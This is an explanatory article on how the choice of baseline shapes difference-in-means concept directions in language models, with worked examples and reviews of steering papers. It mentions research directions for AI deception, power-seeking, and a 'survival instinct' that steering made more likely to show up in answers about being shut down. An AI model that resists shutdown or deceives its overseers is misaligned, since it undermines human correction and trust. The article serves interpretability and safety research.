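# Choosing a baseline for concept directions when a behavior has no opposite

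## Concept directions and the behaviors that have no opposite

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to stand for one concept or behavior, such as happiness, refusal or the Golden Gate Bridge. To find one, researchers usually run the model on texts that show the concept (the target set) and on other texts (the baseline), average the model's internal state over each set, and subtract the baseline average from the target average. They can then use the direction to detect the concept in new text or to push the model towards it.

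The choice of baseline affects the result because the subtraction removes what the two sets share and leaves their differences. Sad text seems like an obvious baseline for happiness. Refusal, deception and power-seeking, which are among the behaviors safety researchers most want to detect and control, have no opposite that obvious, and a concept like a bridge has no opposite at all.

### Activations and the difference in means

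A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists to compute new numbers, then adds those to the lists. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, has 48 layers, and each of its activations holds 1,600 numbers, so an activation can be treated as a point in 1,600-dimensional space.

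Both the position and the layer matter. The activation at each position depends on that token and the ones before it, so researchers often look for a property of a whole passage at its last token. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that activations for a behavior and for its opposite begin to separate about a third of the way through the model's layers.

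Once a researcher has fixed a layer and a position, the calculation is short. Write $h(x)$ for the activation on text $x$, $T$ for the target set and $B$ for the baseline. The difference in means is

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

If the examples come in pairs, one from each set, this equals the average of the differences within the pairs, which is how Panickssery and colleagues write it. Averaging over many examples tends to cancel out the subject, length and wording of individual texts, but only if these vary in the same way in both sets. Any property other than the concept that differs between the target set and the baseline is a confound, and it goes into the direction no matter how many examples the researcher collects.

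Suppose that activations had three entries instead of 1,600, that happy texts averaged (5, 7, 2) and that sad texts averaged (5, 3, 2). The difference in means is (0, 4, 0). The first and third entries cancel because they are the same in both averages, perhaps because both sets consist of English sentences about people's lives. Only the second entry, where the sets differ, remains.

### Reading and steering

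Researchers put such a vector to two uses. Reading means projecting an activation onto the direction, which gives one number for how far the activation lies along it:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the invented example, $s$ is the second entry, so happy texts average 7, sad texts average 3, and a new text with a score of 6 looks more like the happy ones. A cut-off between the two averages turns the score into a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a Python toolkit for this kind of work, leaves out the division, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. By default, it averages the result over all the tokens of a text. In one illustration, which uses a direction for hallucination (stating made-up facts), the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games* scores higher than the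 claim that he wrote *Hamlet*. The paper shows only five such pairs of sentences, too few to measure how accurately the method reads a concept.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the concept and a negative one should weaken it. For example, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) steered a model with a happiness vector and asked it to comfort Alice, whose dog had died. The model replied with sympathy and then called the loss of a pet "a very special and joyful occasion". The magnitude of $\alpha$ is limited in practice, since a large enough value damages the model's ability to write at all.

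### Why happiness is the easy case

Happy and sad text can match in nearly every other respect. "I was so happy to hear about the move" and "I was so sad to hear about the move" have the same subject, the same grammar and almost the same length. The pair also gives the score a natural meaning, at least if the model arranges emotion the way people talk about it, with happy text at one end, sad text at the other, and neutral text such as a bus timetable somewhere in the middle.

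Even when a concept has an opposite, using that opposite as the baseline rests on an assumption. In the LessWrong post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) points out that a vector for love minus hate means both "more love" and "less hate". The two are equivalent only if love and hate lie in exactly opposite directions in the model's activations. Most people who want a more loving model will also be happy with a less hateful one, so the extra effect does little harm here, but with other concepts it can be unwanted.

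Refusal is the clearest example of a behavior with no opposite. Its absence is compliance, which covers almost everything a model does, such as writing a sonnet, fixing a spreadsheet formula or translating a menu. No set of compliant answers can represent all of that, so the researcher has to choose some, and the direction also reflects what those answers have in common. If they were all recipes, the direction would partly represent refusal and partly the absence of food as a topic.

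A model that is not deceiving anyone may be telling the truth, making an honest mistake, or staying silent, and each of these baselines would introduce a different confound. If the target set contains lies and the baseline contains honest, correct answers, the sets differ in truth as well as intent, so a probe built on that difference could flag an innocent mistake as a lie. Using honest mistakes as the baseline would remove that confound, since the statements in both sets would be false, but the sets would then differ in whether the speaker knows the right answer. Using silence as the baseline would mix deceiving with giving an answer.

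A model that isn't seeking power can be indifferent to it, as when it summarizes an email, or averse to it, as when it turns down administrator access. Baseline text that shows aversion discusses power just as the target set does, so the topic should largely cancel, leaving the contrast between wanting power and shunning it. If the baseline text is indifferent, the topic stays in the direction, and a history of the Roman senate might score high even though no one in the conversation is seeking power.

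The Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite. A researcher can use text about other subjects or about another bridge as the baseline, but neither is its opposite in the way that sadness is the opposite of happiness.

### Three meanings of "not X"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "not", because a baseline can be "not X" in at least three ways. It can show the opposite of X, merely lack X, or show something else from the same category, such as anger when X is happiness. The table gives candidates for each concept, and some entries are open to dispute.

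| Concept | Opposite | Mere absence | Another member of its category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Sadness | Text with no marked emotion | Anger, surprise |
| Refusal | Perhaps eager compliance | Any answered request | A clarifying question, a partial answer |
| Deception | Volunteering the truth | An honest answer, an error, silence | Other untrue statements, such as fiction or sarcasm |
| Power-seeking | Turning power down | Indifference to power | Seeking money or praise |
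| Golden Gate Bridge | None | Text about anything else | Brooklyn Bridge, Alcatraz |

Using opposite text as the baseline produces a different direction from using unrelated text. With an opposite, both ends of the direction have a meaning, so steering by a negative multiple pushes the model towards a definite concept. For example, steering a model against a direction built from happy and sad text should make its output sadder. If the direction was built from bridge text and unrelated text, steering against it pushes the model away from the bridge but not towards any particular concept.

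A baseline that merely lacks the concept leaves more in the direction than the other two do. Anything that tends to accompany the concept in the target set, such as a topic, tone or format, stays in the direction unless the baseline has it too. The most systematic version of this choice is mean-centering, which uses the average over broad, ordinary text as the baseline.

Using another member of the category as the baseline does the reverse and removes what the members share. In ojorgensen's example, subtracting the average activation over stories on many themes from the average over stories about sports should remove what is common to stories and leave sports. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. Subtracting activations for text about the Brooklyn Bridge from those for text about the Golden Gate Bridge removes much of what makes the direction about bridges. This is useful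 for telling the two apart, but less useful for getting a model to talk about a bridge.

### How the first methods met the problem

In the 2023 methods that made concept directions popular, the choice of baseline was mostly a practical matter. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used single prompts in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* instead of averages over many. They subtracted the activations for a second, counterbalancing prompt from those for the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a user's text. With "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

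They say they used the second prompt because adding the first alone worked less well and the counterbalance helped specify the intended direction. The evidence they print for this is weak. The failed example with "Love" alone adds the vector at layer 10, although they report elsewhere that the love vector works best at layer 6, so the layer may account for some of the failure. They define the second prompt as the opposite of the first and give "hate or indifference" as examples for love. This mixes two of the three meanings, since hate is the opposite of love and indifference is its absence.

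A wedding has no opposite, so Turner and colleagues tried two substitutes. They first paired a sentence about talking constantly about weddings with its negation. The negated sentence still mentions weddings, so it doesn't fully represent the topic's absence, but the steered model did bring up weddings. At a multiple of 100, the same pair made the model produce broken sentences. They also tried a blank prompt as the baseline. With the best choice of layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations then contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. This vector also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and left its predictions on other sentences almost unchanged.

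That is fairly good evidence that a concept doesn't need an opposite, though a topic you can detect by counting words like "bride" and "groom" is a much easier target than deception. The choice of blank prompt also affects the results. Turner and colleagues found that repeated spaces worked best as a neutral prompt and that the end-of-text marker worked notably poorly.

A true opposite did not guarantee success either. "Anger" and "Calm" are clear opposites, and the vector "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2-XL abusive, but the same pair failed on Llama-1-13B, a larger model.

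In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) studied harder targets, including lying and power-seeking. They called these functions, meaning processes that a model carries out. For each function, they designed an experimental task that requires the model to perform it and a reference task that does not. In principle, this compares the function with its absence. For honesty, though, they contrasted opposed instructions, so the baseline was an opposite.

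Panickssery and colleagues went further and built an opposite into their data, using multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behavior and one that shows what they call its opposite. One question is whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang, as its developers would like. The model processes each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, and the difference in means comes from the activations at that letter. Everything before the letter is identical, so this is a matched baseline, one that resembles the target set in everything except the concept.

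"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" uses questions with two answers, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite, to find directions for seven behaviors, including refusal and a survival instinct. The method worked reasonably well in the paper's own tests. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the survival-instinct direction raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. The 50 test questions had the same two-answer format as the data used to find the direction, so these figures alone could reflect the format rather than the behavior. GPT-4's ratings of free-form answers also shifted as expected, which makes that less likely. But the opposite of a survival instinct could be either indifference to being shut down or a wish to be shut down, and whoever wrote the second answers decided which one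 to use.

The assumption has since been built into the tools. Siddique and colleagues define a steering vector as the difference between "two opposing concepts", and their toolkit's function for generating datasets takes two contrasting words or phrases, such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate".

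## What each baseline leaves in the direction

A simple model of activations makes it possible to work out what each kind of baseline leaves in a concept direction.

### Activations as sums of features

Suppose that a language model has a separate direction for each property of a text, such as being about a landmark or being in French. Researchers call these directions features. An activation is then a constant offset plus a weighted sum of features:

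$$h(x) = c + \sum_i a_i(x)\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i(x)$ is how strongly text $x$ has that feature, and $c$ is an offset that is the same for every text. Real activations fit this description only approximately.

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Write $\bar a_i^{T}$ and $\bar a_i^{B}$ for the average strength of feature $i$ in the target set and the baseline. The offset appears in both averages and cancels, so the difference in means is

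$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar a_i^{T} - \bar a_i^{B}\right) f_i$$

Each feature enters the direction in proportion to its average in the target set minus its average in the baseline. A feature with equal averages cancels out, even if its strength varies widely from text to text. Any feature with a higher average in the target set is added to the direction, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. Features with a higher average in the baseline enter with a minus sign, so the direction also represents the absence of whatever is distinctive about the baseline.

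When a pair consists of the same yes-or-no question with each answer attached, its difference includes the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". The sign of this term depends on which answer matches the behavior, and *TopoSteer* (2026) isolates the term to measure its effect. If "Yes" matches in half the questions, these terms cancel in the average. If it matches in 70% of them, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the difference between the two words stays in the direction, so the direction partly represents saying yes.

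*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the difference in means is the best constant shift from baseline examples to target examples. No other vector, added to every baseline activation, brings the activations closer to their partners in the target set, measured by average squared distance. This result doesn't remove the confounds, because the best shift has to include every average difference between the two sets.

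When no matched counterexamples are available, a common fallback is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, including the target examples, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. The formula covers this case too. If the target examples make up a share $p$ of the dataset, the result is $(1-p)$ times the vector obtained by subtracting the average of only the other examples. It is shorter but points the same way, so including the target examples only changes the right multiple for steering.

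Researchers can estimate the feature strengths with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned features. One method in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) takes the difference in means for each feature, keeps the largest positive and the most negative entries, and sets the rest to zero. The negative entries are the features that were stronger in the baseline, so this method keeps the baseline's most distinctive features by design.

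### An invented example with a bridge

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and only four directions matter: the bridge itself, landmarks in general, the constant offset, and Paris. All four have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The numbers here are invented. Texts about the bridge average (1, 1, 10, 0). They are fully about the bridge and fully about a landmark, have the same large offset as all other text, and are not about Paris.

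The table shows the cosine between the bridge feature and the direction each baseline produces. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Baseline | Baseline average | Resulting direction | Cosine with the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 10, 0) | 0.099 |
| Random text | (0, 0.05, 10, 0) | (1, 0.95, 0, 0) | 0.725 |
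| Other landmarks | (0, 1, 10, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.000 |
| Landmarks mostly from Paris | (0, 1, 10, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0, −0.5) | 0.894 |

If you subtract nothing, the direction is almost entirely offset. This does little harm to reading, because the offset adds the same amount to every text's score and doesn't change the ranking. It matters much more for steering, which adds ten units of offset for every unit of bridge, even though the model's activations already contain that offset.

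Experiments by Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* suggest that this happens in real models too. Adding a raw average, with nothing subtracted, gave degenerate output in 58% of the configurations they tried. They counted a configuration as degenerate if its outputs were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered model's, which usually meant repetitive or incoherent text. Subtracting the average over neutral sentences reduced the share of degenerate configurations to 30%. But they scaled both vectors by the same range of multiples, and a raw average is probably much longer than a difference, so some of the improvement may come from weaker steering.

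A random-text baseline removes the offset but leaves nearly all of the landmark feature, since only about one random text in twenty concerns a landmark. Steering with this direction would add almost as much "landmark" as "bridge". The landmark feature also distorts readings. A text about the Eiffel Tower, at (0, 1, 10, 1), scores 0.69, while the average bridge text scores 1.41 and the average random text 0.03. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would be 0.72, so the Eiffel Tower text would only narrowly avoid being classified as a Golden Gate Bridge text.

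Other landmarks are the ideal baseline here because they match the target set in everything but the bridge. But if most of them are in Paris, the direction also includes "not Paris". A text about the Eiffel Tower then scores −0.45, below a text about tax law, which scores 0. A text comparing the bridge with the Eiffel Tower, at (1, 1, 10, 1), scores 0.45, half as much as a text about the bridge alone, even though both discuss the bridge equally.

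The Paris baseline also gives a higher cosine (0.894) than random text (0.725). A slightly unbalanced matched baseline can therefore still work better than an unmatched one, at least for isolating a single feature.

### Minus signs in real vectors

Experiments with single words show how much the baseline's own traits can matter. A word like "bank" has no opposite, so *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a related word such as "treasury". The model gets a list of clues and has to guess the word. The clues for "bank" might be money, finance, teller and account, and those for "treasury" might be money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues should cancel, leaving what distinguishes a bank from a treasury. *AutoLexSteer* also discards pairs of lists that differ too much in length, since that difference is an obvious confound.

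Each target word has several vectors, each built with a different related word as the baseline. For the three targets whose vectors are compared, "bank", "clinic" and "guilt", the cosines between vectors for the same target are only around 0.3 to 0.4. If every vector were one unit of the target word minus one unit of a related word, and all these words were orthogonal, the cosine would be 0.5. The actual cosines are even lower, so changing the baseline word changes most of the direction.

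The effect is visible in the model's output. The vector built against "treasury" reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but where the model would otherwise have written "lender" or "branch", it tended to write some other related word. Averaging the vectors from five baseline words raised the average score for steering towards the target word from 1.28 to 1.46 out of 2, as judged by GPT-4o, on prompts that already suggested that word. The formula predicts such an improvement, because averaging shrinks each baseline word's minus term to a fifth of its size and leaves the target's term at full weight. The same arithmetic should apply to vectors for real entities.

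Another way to reduce unwanted terms is to match individual activations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each target activation with the most similar baseline activation before subtracting. Subtracting one activation for the word "the" from another can then cancel most of what they share as tokens and leave the difference in context. Several target activations may share one partner, so the method in effect gives more weight to the parts of the baseline that resemble the target set. It can't help remove an unwanted property that no baseline text has.

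### When features overlap

The formula for the direction holds even if the features aren't orthogonal, but the scores and cosines in the bridge example assume that they are. Suppose the bridge and landmark features have a cosine of 0.6, which is plausible for two related ideas. Subtracting other landmarks still leaves exactly the bridge feature, but a text about the Eiffel Tower now scores 0.6 instead of 0 because the landmark feature lies partly along the bridge feature. Even a perfectly matched baseline then doesn't give a score that is specific to the bridge.

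The cosine also becomes a worse measure of how clean a direction is. With the same overlap, the cosine between the direction from random text and the bridge feature rises from 0.725 to 0.90, but the direction contains exactly as much of the landmark feature as before.

One remedy for reading is the Fisher direction, which separates the two averages while keeping the spread within each set small. It is $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix describing how activations vary around their own set's average. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies both methods to a neural network that generates particle-physics data, notes that the difference in means takes only average responses into account, so large individual responses can cancel out. The Fisher direction gives less weight to properties that vary a lot within each set. If the baseline is badly chosen, it can also give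 more weight to a confound. For example, it will give more weight to punctuation if every target text ends in a question mark and no baseline text does, because punctuation then has no spread within either set.

Removing what several concept directions share can also fail. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports on four emotion directions in a speech model, three of which had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with a single shared direction. Removing this shared part changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56, so the two looked much better separated. But steering towards anger stopped working, producing angry speech at a rate of 0.016, lower than with no steering. The shared part evidently included much of what made the anger direction effective.

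Features can also be correlated because they appear in the same texts, even if their directions are orthogonal. For example, texts about the Golden Gate Bridge usually mention San Francisco. A baseline of texts about the city's other sights would remove San Francisco from the bridge direction. But if two properties always appear together, no baseline can separate them.

### Opposite and neutral baselines compared

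Replacing an opposite with neutral text changes which features remain in the direction. Suppose sentiment involves three features: positive feeling, negative feeling, and the expression of any opinion. Positive reviews average (1, 0, 1), negative reviews (0, 1, 1), and neutral descriptions (0, 0, 0). Positive minus negative gives (1, −1, 0), which raises positive feeling and lowers negative feeling. Positive minus neutral gives (1, 0, 1), which raises positive feeling and opinion but leaves negative feeling unchanged.

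Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the opposite baseline on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. They measured the win ratio, which is the share of prompts on which the steered answer expresses the prompt's own sentiment more strongly than the unsteered answer does. The positive-minus-negative vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones. The reversed vector had 0.21 on positive prompts and 0.72 on negative ones. A vector that runs between two meaningful opposites should behave this way, and it is a fault only if the aim is to strengthen whichever sentiment a prompt already has.

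Since that was their aim, they propose subtracting the average over neutral sentences from the average over positive and negative sentences together. With the invented numbers, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), a direction for sentiment in general that favors neither side. They say it preserves the symmetry between the two sides, but their appendix doesn't test this, because the table that separates positive from negative prompts has no row for the vector.

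The only scores for the direction with neutral text subtracted are pooled over both kinds of prompt. On 500 held-out sentiment prompts it had a win ratio of 0.56, where a change with no consistent effect would score about 0.5. That could mean 0.56 on both sides, or 0.90 on one and 0.22 on the other. Adding the raw average of both sides, with nothing subtracted, also scored 0.56, so subtracting neutral text made the output more stable but did not make the steering more effective. The paper describes the baseline as random sentences in one place and as concept-neutral sentences in another, so it is unclear how neutral the baseline was. Random sentences would include some opinions.

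Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the two baselines more directly in their follow-up, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*. They added vectors of equal length to activations from five models and measured the change in a score that separates the two sides of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. Vectors built with the opposite as the baseline moved this score by 0.294 on average, compared with 0.055 for vectors built with a neutral baseline. This suggests that a neutral baseline leaves much of the vector's length in properties that both sides share. It doesn't show that such vectors are worse at adding the concept itself, because the score measured only which side an activation was on, and the test did not involve generated text.

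They also compared the direction found on some topics with the direction for held-out topics, using the squared cosine between the two. For left-leaning political statements in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the squared cosine was 6% with right-leaning statements as the baseline and 65% with neutral descriptions. Right-leaning statements gave the lowest agreement in all five models.

A confound in the example sentences may explain this apparent advantage of the neutral baseline. The left- and right-leaning statements about health insurance both begin their main clause with "I favor", while the neutral one reports that the public is discussing different proposals. Subtracting the neutral sentences therefore leaves in the direction the difference between stating a preference and reporting a debate. That difference is much the same for every topic, whereas the contrast between left and right changes with the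 policy. A direction can therefore be stable across topics because the same confound is present every time, even if it doesn't represent the concept well.

The sentences about depression raise a similar problem. The baseline could describe someone flourishing, someone whose hobbies interest them as much as before, or someone whose hobbies "have not lost their ordinary appeal". In Gemma-2-2B-IT the agreement was 22%, 30% and 68% respectively, and the third baseline, an explicit denial, was highest in all five models. Its wording is also closest to the target sentence, which should remove many confounds. But it always adds the word "not", so some of the agreement could come from a direction for negation.

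### What steering backward means

Subtracting the direction once from the target set's average gives the baseline's average, since $\bar h_T - v = \bar h_B$. Im and Li accordingly describe negative steering as steering with the baseline examples as the target. In their data, the baseline examples show the opposite behavior. If the baseline is neutral text instead, subtracting the direction moves activations toward those of neutral text, and only while some of the concept remains to be removed.

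In the bridge example with other landmarks as the baseline, subtracting the direction once from a bridge text's activation gives (0, 1, 10, 0), an ordinary activation for a text about another landmark. Subtracting it twice gives (−1, 1, 10, 0), where the bridge component is negative. No text in either set has such an activation, and the data don't determine how the model will respond to it. If a text never mentions the bridge, a single subtraction is enough to make its bridge component negative.

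A negative amount of a feature may be meaningful for some concepts but not others. According to earlier work on the geometry of concepts, summarized in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), models represent contrasts such as male and female as directions, but properties with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, as vectors with a fixed magnitude. If so, a text has either about one unit of "animal" or none, and minus one unit doesn't correspond to anything.

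Protein models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words, provide some evidence of this unpredictability. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) reversed the steering of neurons labeled with high or low values of a property. Reversal had the expected opposite effect on a measure of how water-repellent a protein is, but no clear effect in either direction on instability. For molecular weight, reversing either the "low" or the "high" neurons made the proteins heavier. Even labels that name opposites therefore did not guarantee opposite effects, though the result is only suggestive for language models because the study steered individual neurons rather than using differences in means.

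If the baseline has traits of its own, steering backward also pushes the model toward those traits. When the baseline landmarks are mostly from Paris, subtracting the direction twice from a bridge text gives (−1, 1, 10, 1), so the model may start writing about Paris. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the model treats Paris as the opposite of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the association came from the baseline.

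A researcher who uses the direction as a probe also needs to interpret low scores carefully. With the Paris baseline, texts about Paris score lower on the bridge direction than a text about tax law does, even though none of these texts mentions the bridge.

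## Using the average of ordinary text as the baseline

If the baseline texts share a trait, as with the landmarks that were mostly in Paris, subtracting their average also subtracts that trait from the direction. Mean-centering tries to avoid this by averaging over text so varied that no topic or style dominates. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) for behaviors that are hard to define but easy to illustrate with examples. The method doesn't require an opposite behavior or matched counterexamples.

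The vector is the usual difference in means, with activations averaged over all tokens. For the baseline, Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 web texts of under 500 tokens each, sampled from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. To steer, they added the vector at one layer and only at the last token of the text.

### The offset that activations share

If activations pointed in all directions equally, the cosine between two unrelated activations would average about 0. Jorgensen and colleagues found an average above 0 at every layer of the four GPT-2 models, so the activations are centered away from zero. In the two largest, this offset started small and grew over the first few layers. It was also substantial in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, two larger open models, but much smaller in Llama-2.

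Jorgensen and colleagues use a simpler version of the earlier sum of features, writing each activation in the target set as

$$h_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the behavior, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly activation $i$ shows it, $b$ is the offset, and $v_i$ is everything else about that activation. Averaging over the target set gives

$$\bar h_T = \bar\alpha f + b + \bar v$$

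They assume that the $v_i$ are independent and centered on zero, so $\bar v$ shrinks towards zero as the researcher adds examples, leaving $\bar\alpha f + b$. They also assume that the average over broad text is close to $b$, because its many topics should cancel out in the same way. Subtracting that average leaves $\bar\alpha f$, a multiple of the wanted direction. Ordinary text usually shows a little of the behavior too, but this only shortens the result and doesn't change its direction.

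The assumption about $v_i$ fails if the target texts share something besides the behavior. Suppose they have a common topic or style, $s$, so that $v_i = s + w_i$ and only the $w_i$ are centered on zero. The subtraction then gives $\bar\alpha f + s$, so $s$ is a confound.

Jorgensen and colleagues describe $v_i$ as information that the other examples do not share. This definition makes $s$ part of $f$, and the assumption holds. But it also makes $f$ whatever distinguishes the target set from ordinary text, which may not be the behavior the researcher had in mind.

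### The experiments of 2023

Jorgensen and colleagues first tried to make GPT-2 Small less toxic. They had it continue the first halves of 95 toxic comments while steering it with a "loving" vector, which was the average over 500 short loving texts written by GPT-3.5 minus the average over web text. They compared this vector with the unsubtracted average over the loving texts and with the earlier vector "Love" minus "Hate". Two classifiers rated the continuations, and the loving vector with the web-text average subtracted gave both the lowest toxicity and the most positive sentiment.

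This is weak evidence that ordinary text is a better baseline than an opposite, because the comparison also replaced a single word with 500 texts. The comparison with the uncentered vector better isolates the effect of the baseline. However, the paper lists only one steering strength for loving text, so the uncentered vector may not have been tuned separately. The classifiers also didn't rate fluency, and some of the printed continuations are ungrammatical, such as "I'm so so much, but it doesn't feel like me."

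The vector may also have captured some of the loving texts' style. Three of the five printed samples contain the phrase "Forever grateful", and two of the steered continuations repeat "forever" several times. A second vector, built from non-toxic comments with the same web-text baseline, reduced toxicity without making the output much more positive, so the extra properties in each vector depended on the target texts.

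Story genres are a more natural use of the method, since fantasy has no opposite. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres. To find the tokens each vector promotes most, they took its inner product with the vectors GPT-2 XL uses to score possible next tokens. The table shows the top five tokens for each vector at layer 29. Some are pieces of words.

| Genre | With centering | Without centering |
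|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Science fiction | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Sports | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |

Without centering, the top tokens are the same for every genre, so what the three averages have in common hides their differences. After centering, the top tokens clearly reflect each genre.

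The tokens that the centered vectors most disfavor show what the baseline contributed. At layer 1, these include "Reply", "Advertisement" and "News" for fantasy, and "Opinion", "votes" and "Reuters" for science fiction. These words are typical of web pages and have little to do with the opposite of either genre. The vectors therefore represent both the genre and the difference between a GPT-3.5 story and a web page.

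Jorgensen and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story in one genre and steered it towards another. In all three tests, words found only in the target genre's stories became more common than without steering. Because they didn't count words shared between genres, a general shift towards GPT-3.5's storytelling style would not have shown up. These tests also had no uncentered vector for comparison.

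### Function vectors and tuned strengths

The clearest numbers come from function vectors, which are meant to make a model do a task such as naming a country's capital. The model reads prompts that demonstrate the task, such as "hot:cold, old:" for antonyms, and the researcher averages the activations at the final colon. Adding the average from country-capital prompts while the model reads "England:" should make it answer "London".

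Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-J-6B on six tasks and reached an average accuracy of 45.7% with centered vectors at layer 15, compared with 29.2% for uncentered ones. Most of the gain came from naming capital cities and translating English into French. The other four tasks (antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals) improved only slightly.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, largely rule out the possibility that uncentered vectors do worse only because the steering strength didn't suit them. They repeated the comparison on GPT-J-6B, built the web-text baseline the same way, and searched over layers and eight steering strengths for both the centered and uncentered vectors. The table gives the best accuracy they found on five of the tasks.

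| Task | Uncentered | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% |
| Capitalization | 93.2% | 95.0% |

The average rises from about 47% to 62%, a gain of about 15 percentage points, which is close to the original gain. Changing the strength can't replace centering, because a larger multiple adds more of the offset along with more of the task.

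However, centering did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where the offset was largest, but the size of the offset at each layer did not seem to predict the gain. The shared offset therefore explains at best part of when centering works. It is also unclear how much accuracy centering would add in a model like Llama-2, where the offset is small.

### Broad averages in newer work

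More recent researchers have kept the subtraction but changed what they average. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), the direction for a word or short phrase such as "Jupiter" is its activation minus the average activation over 100 varied words. The paper presents this as a simpler alternative to writing many contrasting pairs of prompts. Because the baseline consists of single words, like most of the targets, subtracting it should remove much of the activation that comes from processing a lone word.

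*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares two baselines on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The data come from AxBench, a steering benchmark with example texts for many concepts and one shared set of texts that contain none of them. The usual approach subtracts the average over that concept-free set. The alternative averages the texts for each concept, then subtracts the average of those averages.

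The broader average gave better steering in all three models. The reported gains imply a margin of roughly 0.17 to 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept strength, fluency and instruction following. Most of the text in this baseline expresses some concept, so it isn't ordinary text. It may work better because it removes properties that all such texts share, such as the strained quality of an answer written to include a set theme.

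They also tested what happens when the target texts share a topic. For ten AxBench concepts, they sorted the instructions into five topic clusters and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single cluster.

With the lopsided data, the centered vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction for the dominant topic, so the topic accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length. The vector's steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic's direction from the vector brought the score back up to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop. The topic's contribution is the term $s$ in the model above, and subtracting the broad average did not remove it.

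Removing the topic this way requires knowing which topic to remove. Xenos and colleagues therefore propose a filter that needs no topic labels. It keeps directions in which the target texts vary more than texts for other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 on the lopsided data. The experiment was small and the imbalance was deliberate, so the size of the loss may not be typical, but a researcher who collects examples of a behavior from one source could easily end up with data this lopsided.

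The average may not need to include many concepts. When Xenos and colleagues varied how many other concepts they used, most of the benefit came with the first five to ten. The score peaked at 20 concepts and declined at 50. They also used their filter in these runs, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the average alone.

### Reasoning behaviors and the full dataset

Researchers who study reasoning models use a broad average for a different reason. These models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, in which they may express doubt, test an example, or backtrack (abandon one approach for another). Matched counterexamples for backtracking are hard to write because a chain without it probably comes from an easier problem, and deleting the passage where the model backtracks leaves the rest of the chain without its context.

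*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* uses the average over its full dataset as the baseline, including the passages that show the behavior. The dataset consists of reasoning chains for 500 tasks, written by smaller models that DeepSeek trained to reproduce the reasoning of its R1 model. GPT-4o labeled the passages that showed each behavior, and the average for each behavior covers those passages and the token just before each one.

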